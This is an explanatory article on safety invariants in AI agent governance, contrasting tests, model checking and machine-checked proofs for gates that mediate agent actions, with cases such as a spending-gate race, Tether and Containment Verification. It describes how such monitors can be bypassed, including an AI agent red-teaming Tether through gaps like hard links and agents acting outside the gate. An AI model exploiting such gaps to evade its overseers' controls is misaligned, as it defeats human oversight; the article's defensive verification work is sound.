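# Tested and Proven Safety Invariants in AI Agent Governance

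## What safety invariants, checks and proofs are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or changing a database record, and other software carries them out. An agent governance system decides which of those actions may happen. Its central part is a gate, which checks each proposed action against a policy, the operator's written rules, and allows or refuses the action before it takes effect. The policy is separate from the gate's code, so an operator can change a spending limit without changing the code. The system works only if the agent cannot bypass the gate, a property that security engineers call complete mediation.

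Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes such a gate, a policy engine that intercepts every action before execution, usually in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Gates in other designs can do more than allow or block an action. The gate in Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) can also pause an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. The gate in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also determines what monitoring continues while an approved action runs.

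A gate may also need a record of the agent's earlier steps. A policy might allow an agent to read a confidential file and, separately, to email someone outside the company, but Tallam wants the gate to block the email if the agent has already read the file. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines its policies over the sequence of steps an agent takes.

### Invariants, safety and liveness

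Builders of AI agent governance systems often promise invariants as well as sensible decisions in individual cases. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), gives the standard definition of an invariant as a formula that is true in all states of all possible executions of a program. A state is the value of everything the system keeps track of at one moment. A safety invariant for an agent might be that spending never exceeds the limit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists other candidates for formal treatment, including that nothing executes without authorization and that an agent never delegates more authority than it has. Because an invariant must hold in every state, a single reachable state that breaks it makes the promise false, however rarely the system gets there.

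Invariants are a kind of safety property. The term comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), in which a safety property states that something will not happen and a liveness property states that something must happen. For example, "no payment goes out without approval" is a safety property, and "every approved payment eventually goes out" is a liveness property. A finite log can show a breach of the first, because it can contain an unapproved payment, but not of the second, because a missing payment might still go out later. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later showed that every correctness property of individual executions combines a safety property and a liveness property.

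The distinction matters for gates in particular. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a mechanism can enforce if all it does is watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. The answer is safety properties only, and not even all of those. Such a mechanism cannot see the future, so it cannot base a refusal on what the system will or will not do later. Rules about who may access what are safety properties and pass the test. A promise that nobody is refused a resource forever does not, because any refusal so far might still end. If the designer adds a maximum waiting time, the promise becomes a safety property, since the breach is visible at the moment the time runs out. (*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* includes "eventual termination under bounded retry" in its list of candidate properties. The word "eventual" marks it as liveness unless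 the bound on retries also bounds the wait.)

Forbidding more actions never breaks a safety property, so a gate that refuses every payment keeps every spending limit. Schneider mentions the extreme case, a policy that permits no executions, as a warning about rules that are stricter than intended.

### A gate that must keep spending within 100

Budgets are a simple, realistic example. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents overran their budgets, across 21 software frameworks for running agents. A single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anybody notices. Khan drew the cases from public GitHub issues and does not offer them as an estimate of how common overruns are.

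Take, then, a gate that must keep an agent's total spending within 100. It keeps one number, the amount spent so far, which starts at 0. Its rule is this:

- When the agent asks to pay an amount, add the amount to the number on record.
- If the result is at most 100, let the payment through and store the result as the new number.
- Otherwise refuse the payment and leave the number as it was.

The invariant is the separate statement that at most 100 has left the account in every state the system can reach, after any sequence of requests. The rule covers only one request, so showing that it guarantees the invariant takes some argument or evidence. A programmer would probably begin with tests like these.

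| Test | On record before | Payment requested | Gate's decision | On record after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary payment | 0 | 40 | Allow | 40 |
| A payment that lands on the limit | 40 | 60 | Allow | 100 |
| A payment just over the limit | 100 | 1 | Refuse | 100 |

All three pass, and they are sensible tests. The rule nevertheless has a defect that none of them reaches.

The example also assumes that the gate's number and the money in the account change together. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) covers a fuller version of the problem, in which an agent pays merchants within a budget, and treats the two separately. The gate keeps a ledger of spending limits, while the payment provider keeps its own records of the limits it has issued, for instance on single-use virtual cards, and of the charges against them. The budget relies on two conditions. First, only the gate may ask the provider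 for a card, it must write the limit into the ledger before each request, and nobody may remove or lower an entry afterwards. Second, the provider must keep the charges on each card within its limit, including fees and retries, and accept no charge without a card or similar instruction behind it. The operator can design the ledger carefully, but the second condition depends on another company's system.

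### Grades of support

The claim "The system guarantees that spending stays within 100" can have very different bases. The table lists seven, with the range of cases each one covers. A formal model (rows five and six) is a mathematical description of a system's states and permitted steps.

| Support for the invariant | What someone has done | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in a document | Written the invariant down | None |
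| Check in the code | Written code to enforce it | Every request passes through the check, but no evidence yet that the check is right for any of them |
| Tests | Run the code and compared the results with the expected ones | The inputs tried |
| Argument on paper | Reasoned from the design to the invariant, for a human reader | All inputs, if the reasoning is sound |
| Bounded model check | Had a program search every behaviour of a model up to a stated size | All inputs up to that size |
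| Machine-checked proof for a model | Had a program verify each step of a proof about the model | All inputs the model admits |
| Machine-checked proof for the code | Had a program verify each step of a proof about the code itself | All inputs to the code, under the proof's assumptions |

The difference between the first two rows matters. *Bounded Loops* (2026) deals with programs that run an agent repeatedly until a task is done. It has the operator write the maximum number of attempts, the token budget and the time limit into a file before the run starts. Its whole account of spending depends on the difference between a bound declared in that file and a bound that the software enforces.

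A check can also be incorrect. *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, lets one agent hand part of its budget to another and deducts the amount from the first agent's allowance, so that the same money can't be spent twice. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, which increased the first agent's allowance. The developers fixed this in version 0.0.4.

Microsoft reports more than 9,500 tests for its toolkit, along with continuous fuzzing, which means feeding a program machine-generated inputs to find failures. Tallam wrote a reference implementation, a working program that shows how the design behaves, and ran it on 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, each up to six steps deep. The authority at the end of every chain was what the definition required, and the program rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on authority that the delegating agent lacked. These results are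 good evidence about the core of the design, but they cover only the chains tested. Tallam classes the work as property-based testing and leaves formal verification to future work.

Tallam supports the invariants themselves with arguments on paper. Lamport's 1977 paper calls a proof informal if it is rigorous enough to convince an intelligent and sceptical human, and formal if it is detailed enough for a computer to check. This distinction separates Tallam's arguments from the later rows of the table. Some work, such as *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), falls between the two. *ACM* writes its rules as a formal specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, but supports them by running a reference implementation and acknowledges that no machine has verified the complete governance model.

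Bounded model checking uses an automated search instead of a human reader. A specification in Lamport's language TLA+ defines a system's initial states and permitted steps, and a program called TLC then explores every state that a finite version of the system can reach. If TLC finds a state that violates an invariant, it returns the sequence of steps that led there. *AgentRFC* (2026) uses TLC to check 11 invariants for agent communication protocols, each in a separate run because TLC would otherwise stop at the first violation. For the spending gate, a search over one, two or three payments in whole amounts from 1 to 100 would cover 1,010,100 sequences, compared with the handful in the tests. It would not cover a fourth payment or amounts outside that range.

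*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes invariants as "proven in TLA+", which can obscure the fact that TLC searched a bounded state space. The extended model's constants are three kinds of capability (read, financial and admin) and two kinds of resource (public and sensitive). One invariant requires that at least one combination of capability and resource be refused. Admin access to a sensitive resource is refused because its risk score of 75 exceeds the threshold of 70. TLC found no violation in any reachable state. That result is complete for those constants, but anyone who adds a fourth kind of capability has to run the search again.

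A proof removes the bound by induction. Lamport's 1977 example is a buffer with room for *b* messages, where one process puts messages in and another takes them out. The invariant is that the number of messages stays between 0 and *b*. Lamport attaches a condition to each point in the two programs, then proves that the conditions hold at the start and that if they hold before any step, they hold after it. Because the processes run side by side, the second part includes showing that a step by one process cannot make a condition attached to the other false. It follows that the number of messages stays between 0 and *b* in runs of any length and for a buffer of any size.

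Such a proof covers only the description that went into it. Covering the code requires a proof about the program itself, which few systems have; the seL4 operating-system kernel is a well-known example. Khan's budget library partly does this for one property. It uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it after handing it to another agent. This guarantee applies to the source code, and Khan leaves open whether the compiled program respects the spending cap in every case.

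Khan also publishes a table listing the status of each of the library's properties. The compiler enforces the ban on copying, and arithmetic at run time enforces the cap. Only measurements support the estimate of what a call will cost, and the library does not verify that the provider reports its charges truthfully. The strength of support therefore differs by property, so a phrase like "a verified system" leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know.

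The seven grades do not quite form a ranking from worst to best, because a machine-checked proof for a model covers every input the model admits but never runs the code that will handle the money. A test does run that code, though on very few inputs. None of the grades covers the agent's own reasoning. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* limits formal methods to the deterministic controls around the language model and does not apply them to the model's open-ended reasoning.

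### Verification and validation

Everything in the table concerns verification, the question of whether the builders built the system to its specification. Validation is the question of whether the specification was the right one. (Papers on agent governance often say "validated" when they mean that a program passed its tests, which is verification in this sense.)

Verifying the spending gate means checking whether more than 100 can ever leave the account, while validating it means checking whether that is what the owner wanted to prevent. The owner may want the 100 to include fees, as the budget in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does, or may care more about who receives the money. A gate that lets the agent pay exactly 100 to a fraudster still meets its specification. Khan's cap has a subtler gap because it limits the spending that the provider reports, which equals the bill only if the reports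 are accurate.

Microsoft's toolkit and Tallam's architecture both come with running code and tests, but neither Microsoft's announcement nor Tallam's paper offers a machine-checked proof. People disagree about whether such architectures need a formal model before anyone should trust their invariants. Some say they do, because an invariant is a claim about every reachable state and tests cover only some of them. Others say well-tested running code can be enough, since the code is what moves the money and a model of it may be wrong. A third group prefers to build a small model of the gate's central decisions and regularly check that the code still behaves as the model permits.

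## The case for requiring a formal model

People who want a formal model before they trust an architecture point out that an invariant covers every reachable state, while a test run visits only some of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) recommends proofs as well as unit tests for access rules that AI systems write, because the possible inputs are infinite.

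Another argument for requiring a model is that an invariant such as "Spending never exceeds 100 in any reachable state" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as a state and which steps lead from one state to the next. A formal model consists of those decisions, so on this view a team that publishes an invariant without a model has not finished stating it. The spending gate from the introduction fails for this reason.

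### A race in the spending gate

The gate's rule treats checking a payment and making it as one event. In running software they are usually separate steps, because paying requires calling another company's server and waiting for an answer. If a second request arrives during the wait, the gate checks it against a number that does not yet reflect the first payment.

| Step | What happens | Number on record | Money gone from the account |
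|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate checks request A for 60. Since 0 + 60 is at most 100, it approves. | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The gate checks request B for 60 against the same 0 and approves. | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The gate pays A and stores its result, 60. | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | The gate pays B and stores its result, also 60. | 60 | 120 |

The gate has overspent by 20, and its own record shows 60. An operator who looked only at the record would see nothing wrong.

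The three tests in the introduction missed this because they sent one payment at a time. Two requests, each with a check and a payment, can interleave in six orders. In four of them, both checks come before either payment, and 120 leaves the account. In the two safe orders, one request finishes before the other begins, as happens in a test written as a plain list of calls. A programmer who suspected a race could test for it, but timing decides which order occurs, so the faulty gate might pass the same test many times. Even the search over 1,010,100 payment sequences would miss the problem if its model treated each request's check and payment as a single step.

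*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and neither sees what the other is doing, so together they can spend $105,000. Database researchers call this kind of failure write skew.

Sterling encountered this problem in healthcare billing, where the shared quantity was a patient's status rather than a sum of money. Under the rules of Arizona's AHCCCS programme, a patient with more than 90 days of abstinence may have three detailed drug tests in 90 days. Suppose such a patient has a detailed test on 23 March, then a quick screening test detects opioids on 26 March. The clinic orders a second detailed test to confirm the result. But the relapse has moved the patient into a group allowed only one detailed test a week, so the programme will not pay for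 the second. A billing agent that still holds the old status would approve the claim.

### The repair and its proof

The usual repair is to reserve the money before paying. The new gate keeps two numbers, both starting at 0. "Spent" is the total paid out, and "reserved" is the total of payments that the gate has approved but not yet completed. Every amount must be greater than 0. The gate has three kinds of step:

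- **Reserve.** When the agent asks to pay an amount, the gate adds it to spent and reserved. If the result is at most 100, the gate approves the payment and adds the amount to reserved. Otherwise it refuses and changes nothing.
- **Pay.** When an approved payment goes through, the gate subtracts the amount from reserved and adds it to spent.
- **Cancel.** When an approved payment fails, the gate subtracts the amount from reserved.

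Each step has to be atomic, meaning that no other step can happen halfway through it. The call to the payment company can take as long as it needs, because the money stays reserved in the meantime. (Cancelling is safe only once the payment has definitely failed. If the gate cancels because an answer is late, the money may already have gone.)

The invariant to prove is spent + reserved ≤ 100. The proof uses induction, as Lamport's proof about the message buffer does. It checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each kind of step preserves it. Here *a* denotes the amount in question.

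- **Start.** 0 + 0 = 0.
- **Reservation approved.** The new total is spent + reserved + *a*, which the gate has just found to be at most 100.
- **Reservation refused.** Neither number changes.
- **Payment.** The new total is (spent + *a*) + (reserved − *a*), which equals the old one.
- **Cancellation.** The total falls by *a*.

The gate has no other steps, so the invariant holds after any number of requests in any order. Reserved is a sum of positive amounts, so it can't fall below 0, and spent is therefore at most 100. In the race above, request A now reserves 60, and the gate refuses request B because 0 + 60 + 60 is 120, which is over 100.

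The condition that amounts are positive is necessary, though it looks like a formality. Suppose the gate accepted negative amounts, as an early version of the *Concordat* library did when agents shared out budgets. An agent could reserve −50 and then 150. The total would be 100, so the gate would approve both. After it paid the 150, its books would show spent at 150 and reserved at −50. The invariant would still hold, but the owner would have spent 150. The proof fails at its last line, which requires reserved to be at least 0, so anyone writing it out would have to notice the problem.

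The owner cares about "spent ≤ 100", but induction cannot prove it directly, because the prover may assume only that statement about the state before each step. A state with 60 spent and 60 reserved satisfies "spent ≤ 100", but paying the reserved 60 brings the total spent to 120, so the payment case of the proof fails. The repaired gate never reaches that state, but "spent ≤ 100" does not exclude it. The statement is therefore true in every reachable state but not inductive, and the prover has to find a stronger statement that is inductive and implies it. Supporters of formal models consider this extra work part of the benefit, because examining the failed case leads the prover to approved but unpaid money, which the original gate did not track.

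### How much of a system can anyone prove?

This proof is short because the gate has two numbers and three kinds of step. James Anderson made smallness a requirement in a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force. Anderson's reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data or other resources. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete. A gate for AI agents is a reference monitor that checks an agent instead of a program. Anderson required tests as well as analysis, so the 1972 standard doesn't settle the argument in favour of proof, but a handful of passing examples cannot meet its requirement for completeness.

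*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues, made a much more ambitious proposal. It called for a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. For a payment agent, the model might have to cover merchants, banks and fraudsters as well as the gate's two numbers.

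Some of the people drawn to that programme have since turned to smaller targets. The newsletter *Progress in GSAI*, named after the paper, dropped that name at the end of 2025 and now covers formal methods and AI security directly. Its author still liked the paper but, in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), called it "very scifi" and saw more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody does by default. The author also felt that the word "guarantee" fits poorly with the idea of several imperfect layers of defence. Recent proofs about agent gates fit this narrower aim because they cover the software around the AI and not the rest of the world.

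Even for a gate, "formally verified" can refer to three different objects.

- **The gate's program.** A proof might show that, whatever limit the operator sets, the program never lets spent + reserved exceed it.
- **The policy.** Suppose the operator caps each of three merchants at 40. The program can apply every cap perfectly while the agent spends 120, so a total limit of 100 needs a proof about the three rules taken together.
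- **Complete mediation in the deployment.** If the agent also has a card number that the gate doesn't control, the other two proofs still hold and the money still goes.

The machine-checked results for agent systems mostly cover the program, the policy or both. These systems rely on assumptions for complete mediation, and in some cases tests support those assumptions.

### Tether: proofs about the engine and the policy

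*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for coding agents that run terminal commands. A command's text may reveal little about its effects, since one line can start a script that reads many files and contacts a server. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its calls to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. From these records it infers a sequence of abstract actions, drawn from a list of 11 that includes read, copy and upload. A monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, compares the actions with the policy. Tether then makes the command's effects permanent or discards them.

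The monitor labels files, from Public to Secret, and also labels the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has read so far. In the paper's running example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the same upload command. The monitor allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label.

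Some of the Lean theorems are about the engine and hold for every policy in Tether's language. Adding permissive rules cannot undo a refusal by an existing rule. No other rule can override a policy that the operator has marked as required. The order of the rules makes no difference. A refused action does not change the monitor's security state.

Another theorem is specific to the 24-rule policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments. It establishes seven invariants for every initial state and every finite sequence of allowed abstract actions.

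| Invariant | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent's context starts without Secret data, none ever enters it |
| No tainted escalation | Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it cannot gain higher privileges |
| System integrity | The agent cannot modify, create or delete protected system paths, apart from listed exemptions |
| No tainted protected edits | Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it cannot modify any protected path except caches |
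| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts or the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data reaches a host on the blocklist |
| Host allowlist | Where an allowlist exists, the agent has no network contact with hosts outside it, the local network or the application's services |

The core of the proof of "no secret access" has the same structure as the proof for the spending gate. The agent's context starts with a label no higher than Sensitive. Reading a file with a higher label raises the context's label to match, but the policy blocks the agent from reading any file labelled above Sensitive. A matching rule covers data from the network, and no other abstract action changes the context's label. The theorem also tracks the data itself, so a file marked Secret at the start cannot reach the agent through a chain of copies.

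A person can check that one invariant by hand. The case for using a machine is strongest when there are seven to check against 24 rules, 11 actions and long lists of exempted folders and hosts. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, and Lean guards against its mistakes by rejecting any proof with a faulty step. If an invariant is false, the language model instead looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean confirms that the sequence does so.

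All of this concerns abstract actions, and it applies to a real terminal only if Tether translates commands into those actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues list the translation among the parts a user has to trust, along with the operating-system kernel, the tracing, the file-system layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime. They test the translation with a fuzzer, which generates a random workflow, such as a chain of copies ending in an upload, and feeds it to the monitor both as abstract actions and as a real shell script that Tether has to trace. The decisions and final labels should be the same in both cases.

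They also had an AI agent attack the whole system. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they repaired gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. The faults they report were in the unproven translation, as supporters of proof can fairly point out, but more theorems about the monitor would not have found those faults.

In replays of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 91.6% of the same attacks in its default setting and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. However, Sistla and colleagues refined their policy on traces from the benchmarks, so Tether may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Its scope also excludes background processes, database queries, and attacks whose harm lies in the content, such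 as a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

### Containment Verification: a proof that allows for any AI

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, wanted a guarantee that would not depend on the AI's training or capability. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI as a method with no body. Because the method has no code to analyse, the verifier must allow for any action of the declared type at any moment, and it accepts the surrounding program only if the program is safe for all such actions. The advantage of this very pessimistic model is that no discovery about the real AI can show it to be too optimistic about which actions the AI might take.

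The main theorem has two premises. The first is that an abstract model of the gate obeys the safety policy for every possible sequence of actions. The second is that a more detailed model refines the abstract one. Refinement requires the two models to start in matching states. It also requires that, for each step of the detailed model, the abstract model has a step with the same action, a corresponding outside effect and a matching result, and that the detailed step is safe if the abstract step is. It follows that every run of the detailed model obeys the policy, whatever the AI does.

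The proof starts with any run of the detailed model and matches its initial state, then each step in turn, to the abstract model. This gives a run of the abstract model with the same actions in the same order. Every step of that run is safe by the first premise, and the matching implies that the detailed run is safe too.

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with four kinds of action. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on a list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny checked the proofs and compiled the verified source into the Python program that runs.

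The guarantee depends on complete mediation, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the gate's interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. They assume it and recommend sandboxing to support it. A user must also trust the policy, the relation between the models, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the language model's text into a typed action. The width of the interface also matters. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the guarantee is no stronger than whatever limits the shell has. Tether's tracing addresses that case, but it makes the trusted part of the system much larger.

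The formal model also leaves out concurrency. If the spending gate were proven by this method, the theorem would establish that no sequence of requests breaks the limit. But if the deployed software handled two requests at once, with the check and the payment as separate steps, the race condition could return and the theorem would still be true.

### Proofs about policies alone

NVIDIA's OpenShell software runs agents in sandboxes, where a supervisor program checks outgoing requests against the operator's policy. The supervisor can, for example, allow an agent to read through a web service but block it from writing. NVIDIA's policy prover analyzes the policy to establish whether the permissions it grants stay within boundaries the operator has set.

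The prover checks whether a proposed policy allows any action that the widest policy the operator would accept does not. It passes this question to Z3, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical constraints. If no such action exists, the proposed policy stays within the widest acceptable one for every action the model can describe. If one does, the operator gets a concrete example, such as a particular program sending a write request to a particular GitHub address.

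The developer zredlined (2026) describes an April version of the prover in *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*. Its two built-in questions are whether data can leave the sandbox, for instance through a destination whose traffic the supervisor doesn't inspect, and whether the agent can write somewhere the operator meant to be read-only.

These results cover only the permissions in the model. A prototype of the boundary check returned "unsupported" for deny rules, query parameter limits and network address ranges, which is much better than a false pass. The proof does not cover the supervisor's own code or show that all of the agent's traffic reaches the supervisor. The user also has to trust Z3's result, whereas Lean has a small kernel that checks each step of a finished proof.

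The boundary question also covers only one action at a time. That is enough for rules about who may contact which server, but a limit on total spending depends on earlier payments, so it needs a model with states and steps, like the one for the repaired gate.

Google's verifier for CEL, a small language for writing rules, helps with the related problem of checking whether a rewritten rule still means the same as the original. In Google's example, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443 in production. An AI agent shortens the rule by stating the production condition once, but omits the brackets around the two ports, so the new version allows port 443 everywhere. Both versions would pass tests that try both ports in production. The mistake appears only on port 443 outside production, and a solver can find that case without a tester having to think of it.

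### Guarantees without machine-checked proofs

Sterling addresses the shared budget problem with an architecture called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only its own part of the system's state and can only propose changes. A central component sees the whole state and checks the state that each proposal would produce against a list of invariants. Only this component can change the state. Sterling proves that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, every reachable state does too, for any correctly typed program and any sequence of language model outputs. The idea behind the proof is simple, because the central component never makes a change that would break an invariant.

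Sterling reasons in the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for programs, and puts the proofs in an appendix. The paper's description of its method mentions no proof assistant, so these are best taken as proofs on paper, like the one for the repaired spending gate. They may still be correct, but a reader who doubts a step has to check it by hand, and the published code needs separate evidence that it matches the mathematics. Sterling concedes that real software has bugs and advises wrapping each agent in a separate governance layer that monitors for the behaviour the theorems exclude. The design also lets a human supervisor commit changes that violate an invariant, so an auditor would want to know how often that happens.

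Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, claims a "formal guarantee" on a different basis. Faramesh converts each proposed action into a standard form so that differently worded requests with the same effect get the same treatment. A decision function then permits, defers or denies the action. The central invariant is that an action executes if and only if the function returns "permit", and Fatmi calls any execution path around the function "non-conformant". A conforming system therefore has complete mediation by definition, but this doesn't establish that any particular installation conforms. Fatmi also assumes that the software that carries out actions obeys the decisions. The paper lists definitions, architecture and enforcement rules among its contributions, but no machine-checked proof.

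The evidence for Faramesh comes from measurements on one developer's workstation. The software that carried out actions required a signed authorization tied to the exact action, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's formula means that about seven in every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid authorization. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose, which may well be the explanation. Still, a single unauthorized execution is enough to refute an invariant, even though 0.9993 is a good score for a filter.

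Another test sent a million copies of the same request through 64 parallel workers, and no action ran twice. Faramesh achieves this with an atomic operation that changes a stored value only if no other worker has changed it first. The spending gate needs the same kind of operation for its reservations. But Faramesh applies the operation to a fingerprint of the action, so it prevents the same payment from going out twice. Two different payments of 60 have different fingerprints, so the test doesn't show whether both would be allowed on a budget of 100.

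## The case for trusting a tested reference implementation

People who are content with well-tested running code point out that a proven gate still depends on a lot of ordinary software. They expect most failures to come from that software, so they would rather spend their time running it.

The proof for the repaired spending gate fits on half a page, but it assumes that each step is atomic and that each payment fails at most once. A database with the wrong settings might let two reservations overlap. The payment company might report the same failed payment twice, and a gate that cancelled the reservation twice would free money that another payment still needed. Testing with the real database and the payment company's practice server can reveal both problems.

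Supporters of this view can argue that a proof earns trust much as a program does, through people who check it and use it, and that a program can sometimes earn enough trust without a proof. They don't have to claim that tests prove an invariant.

### Who reads a proof?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) made the best-known version of this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in other work, where a mistake would probably show. Publishing a proof isn't enough by itself. The paper describes American and Japanese topologists who announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's work, and opinion favored one result only after a third group produced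 a proof supporting it.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs about programs would never get this treatment, because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer can't follow the proof and has to trust the verifier. Real programs also change constantly, and their specifications can be as long and error-prone as the code.

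Dijkstra dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Proof assistants such as Lean later made a more useful reply possible. Thousands of people use Lean's small kernel on unrelated mathematics, so the social process still happens, but it applies to the checker instead of each proof. People still have to read the theorem's statement, which can be short. A team could discuss Tether's seven invariants in a meeting without opening the proofs.

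The argument also counts against many test suites. If developers write thousands of tests for their own program and no outsider reads them, those tests have been through no more of a social process than the 20,000-line proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis give a reason to trust code that many independent people have used and examined, which is a much higher standard than passing its tests.

### Proofs and physical machines

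The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. People can prove things about an algorithm as they do in geometry, because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. We can use a proof to predict what the machine will do only if the compiler, processor and memory behave as assumed in the proof, and only observation can support that assumption. For example, we can prove that two payments of 60 exceed a limit of 100, but we can only predict that a particular server will refuse the second payment.

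Ten verification specialists wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer's article attacked a claim to absolute certainty that people in the field did not make. Sistla and colleagues don't claim absolute certainty for Tether either, since they list what its users have to trust.

Fetzer's argument shows that a proof is not enough by itself, but tests have a similar weakness. A passed test supports a prediction about later behavior only if the machine, its software and its workload stay sufficiently similar.

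Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises related doubts about the hope that proofs could guarantee that AI systems won't cause major harm in the physical world. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology offer no complete set of rules from which to derive such a guarantee. Even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Anyone who relied on a guarantee about a physical device would also have to keep inspecting the device.

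Dickson's objection is a serious one to the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but a much weaker one to a proof about a spending gate. The gate's state is just two numbers, and its rules are complete because people wrote them. The difficulties Dickson describes arise only when a guarantee depends on facts outside the gate, such as a guarantee that the agent never pays a fraudster. Testers face the same difficulties there, since they can't try every fraud.

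These three arguments make it reasonable to trust a program without a proof if people have examined it thoroughly in other ways, and a reference implementation gives them something to examine. But the arguments don't justify skipping a proof that takes half a page.

### Building the design and finding the gaps

At its simplest, a reference implementation shows that a design can be built. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* tracks the prompts, models, tools and other parts of an agent system, and which parts a change affects. Its Python program converts configurations from three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, into one format. CrewAI turned out to determine part of its workflow only at run time, so the converter needs extra information to fill in the missing links. This would have been hard to discover from the design alone.

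Building an implementation also exposes unclear or mistaken passages in a specification. In *ACM*, two of the 27 test scenarios initially revealed inconsistencies between the specification and the program, and the project refined the rules themselves before finishing the tests.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* contains gaps that a programmer would soon meet. It describes the states that a request can be in and which state may follow which. A request may go from "normalized", where the system has put the objective into a structured form, to "escalated", where a person decides what to do, and then straight to "executing". On that route it never enters the "authorized" or "planned" state. The person's decision may well count as authorization, and a separate invariant still forbids consequential actions without valid authority. But the system normally prepares the directive that limits the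 work in the "planned" state, so the programmer has to decide where the directive comes from on this route. (A model checker could find the same route.)

One of the ten AOS invariants requires a delegated budget to stay within the parent's. Under that rule, an agent with a budget of 100 could give 60 to each of two helpers. The paper's mathematical section adds that the combined budgets of concurrent helpers must not exceed the parent's remaining budget, and that the accounting must be atomic. Someone who implemented only the list of invariants could therefore recreate the race in the spending gate. A test with two simultaneous delegations would reveal the missing rule.

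### Independent implementations and conformance suites

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has long relied on working programs. David Clark, one of its leading figures, summed up its approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) formally required at least two teams to implement a specification from different code bases, and their programs to work together, before it could move up from the lowest of three levels. Any feature without two such implementations had to be removed. The IETF now has two levels, but it still requires two independent implementations for the higher one.

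The rule works because it tests the text as well as the programs. Suppose two teams build a spending gate from the sentence "Total spending must stay within 100". One counts approved payments that are still pending, and the other counts only completed payments. If an agent requests 60 and then another 60 before the first payment completes, one gate refuses the second request and the other allows it. This disagreement exposes the ambiguity in the sentence without the need for a formal model.

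Agreement between separately written implementations is limited evidence that they are correct, because both teams may have made the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that when 27 separately written versions of a program were run on a million inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. The specification itself can also be wrong. In 2009, researchers found that an attacker could insert data at the start of someone else's session in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The flaw affected software from many vendors because they had followed the standard correctly.

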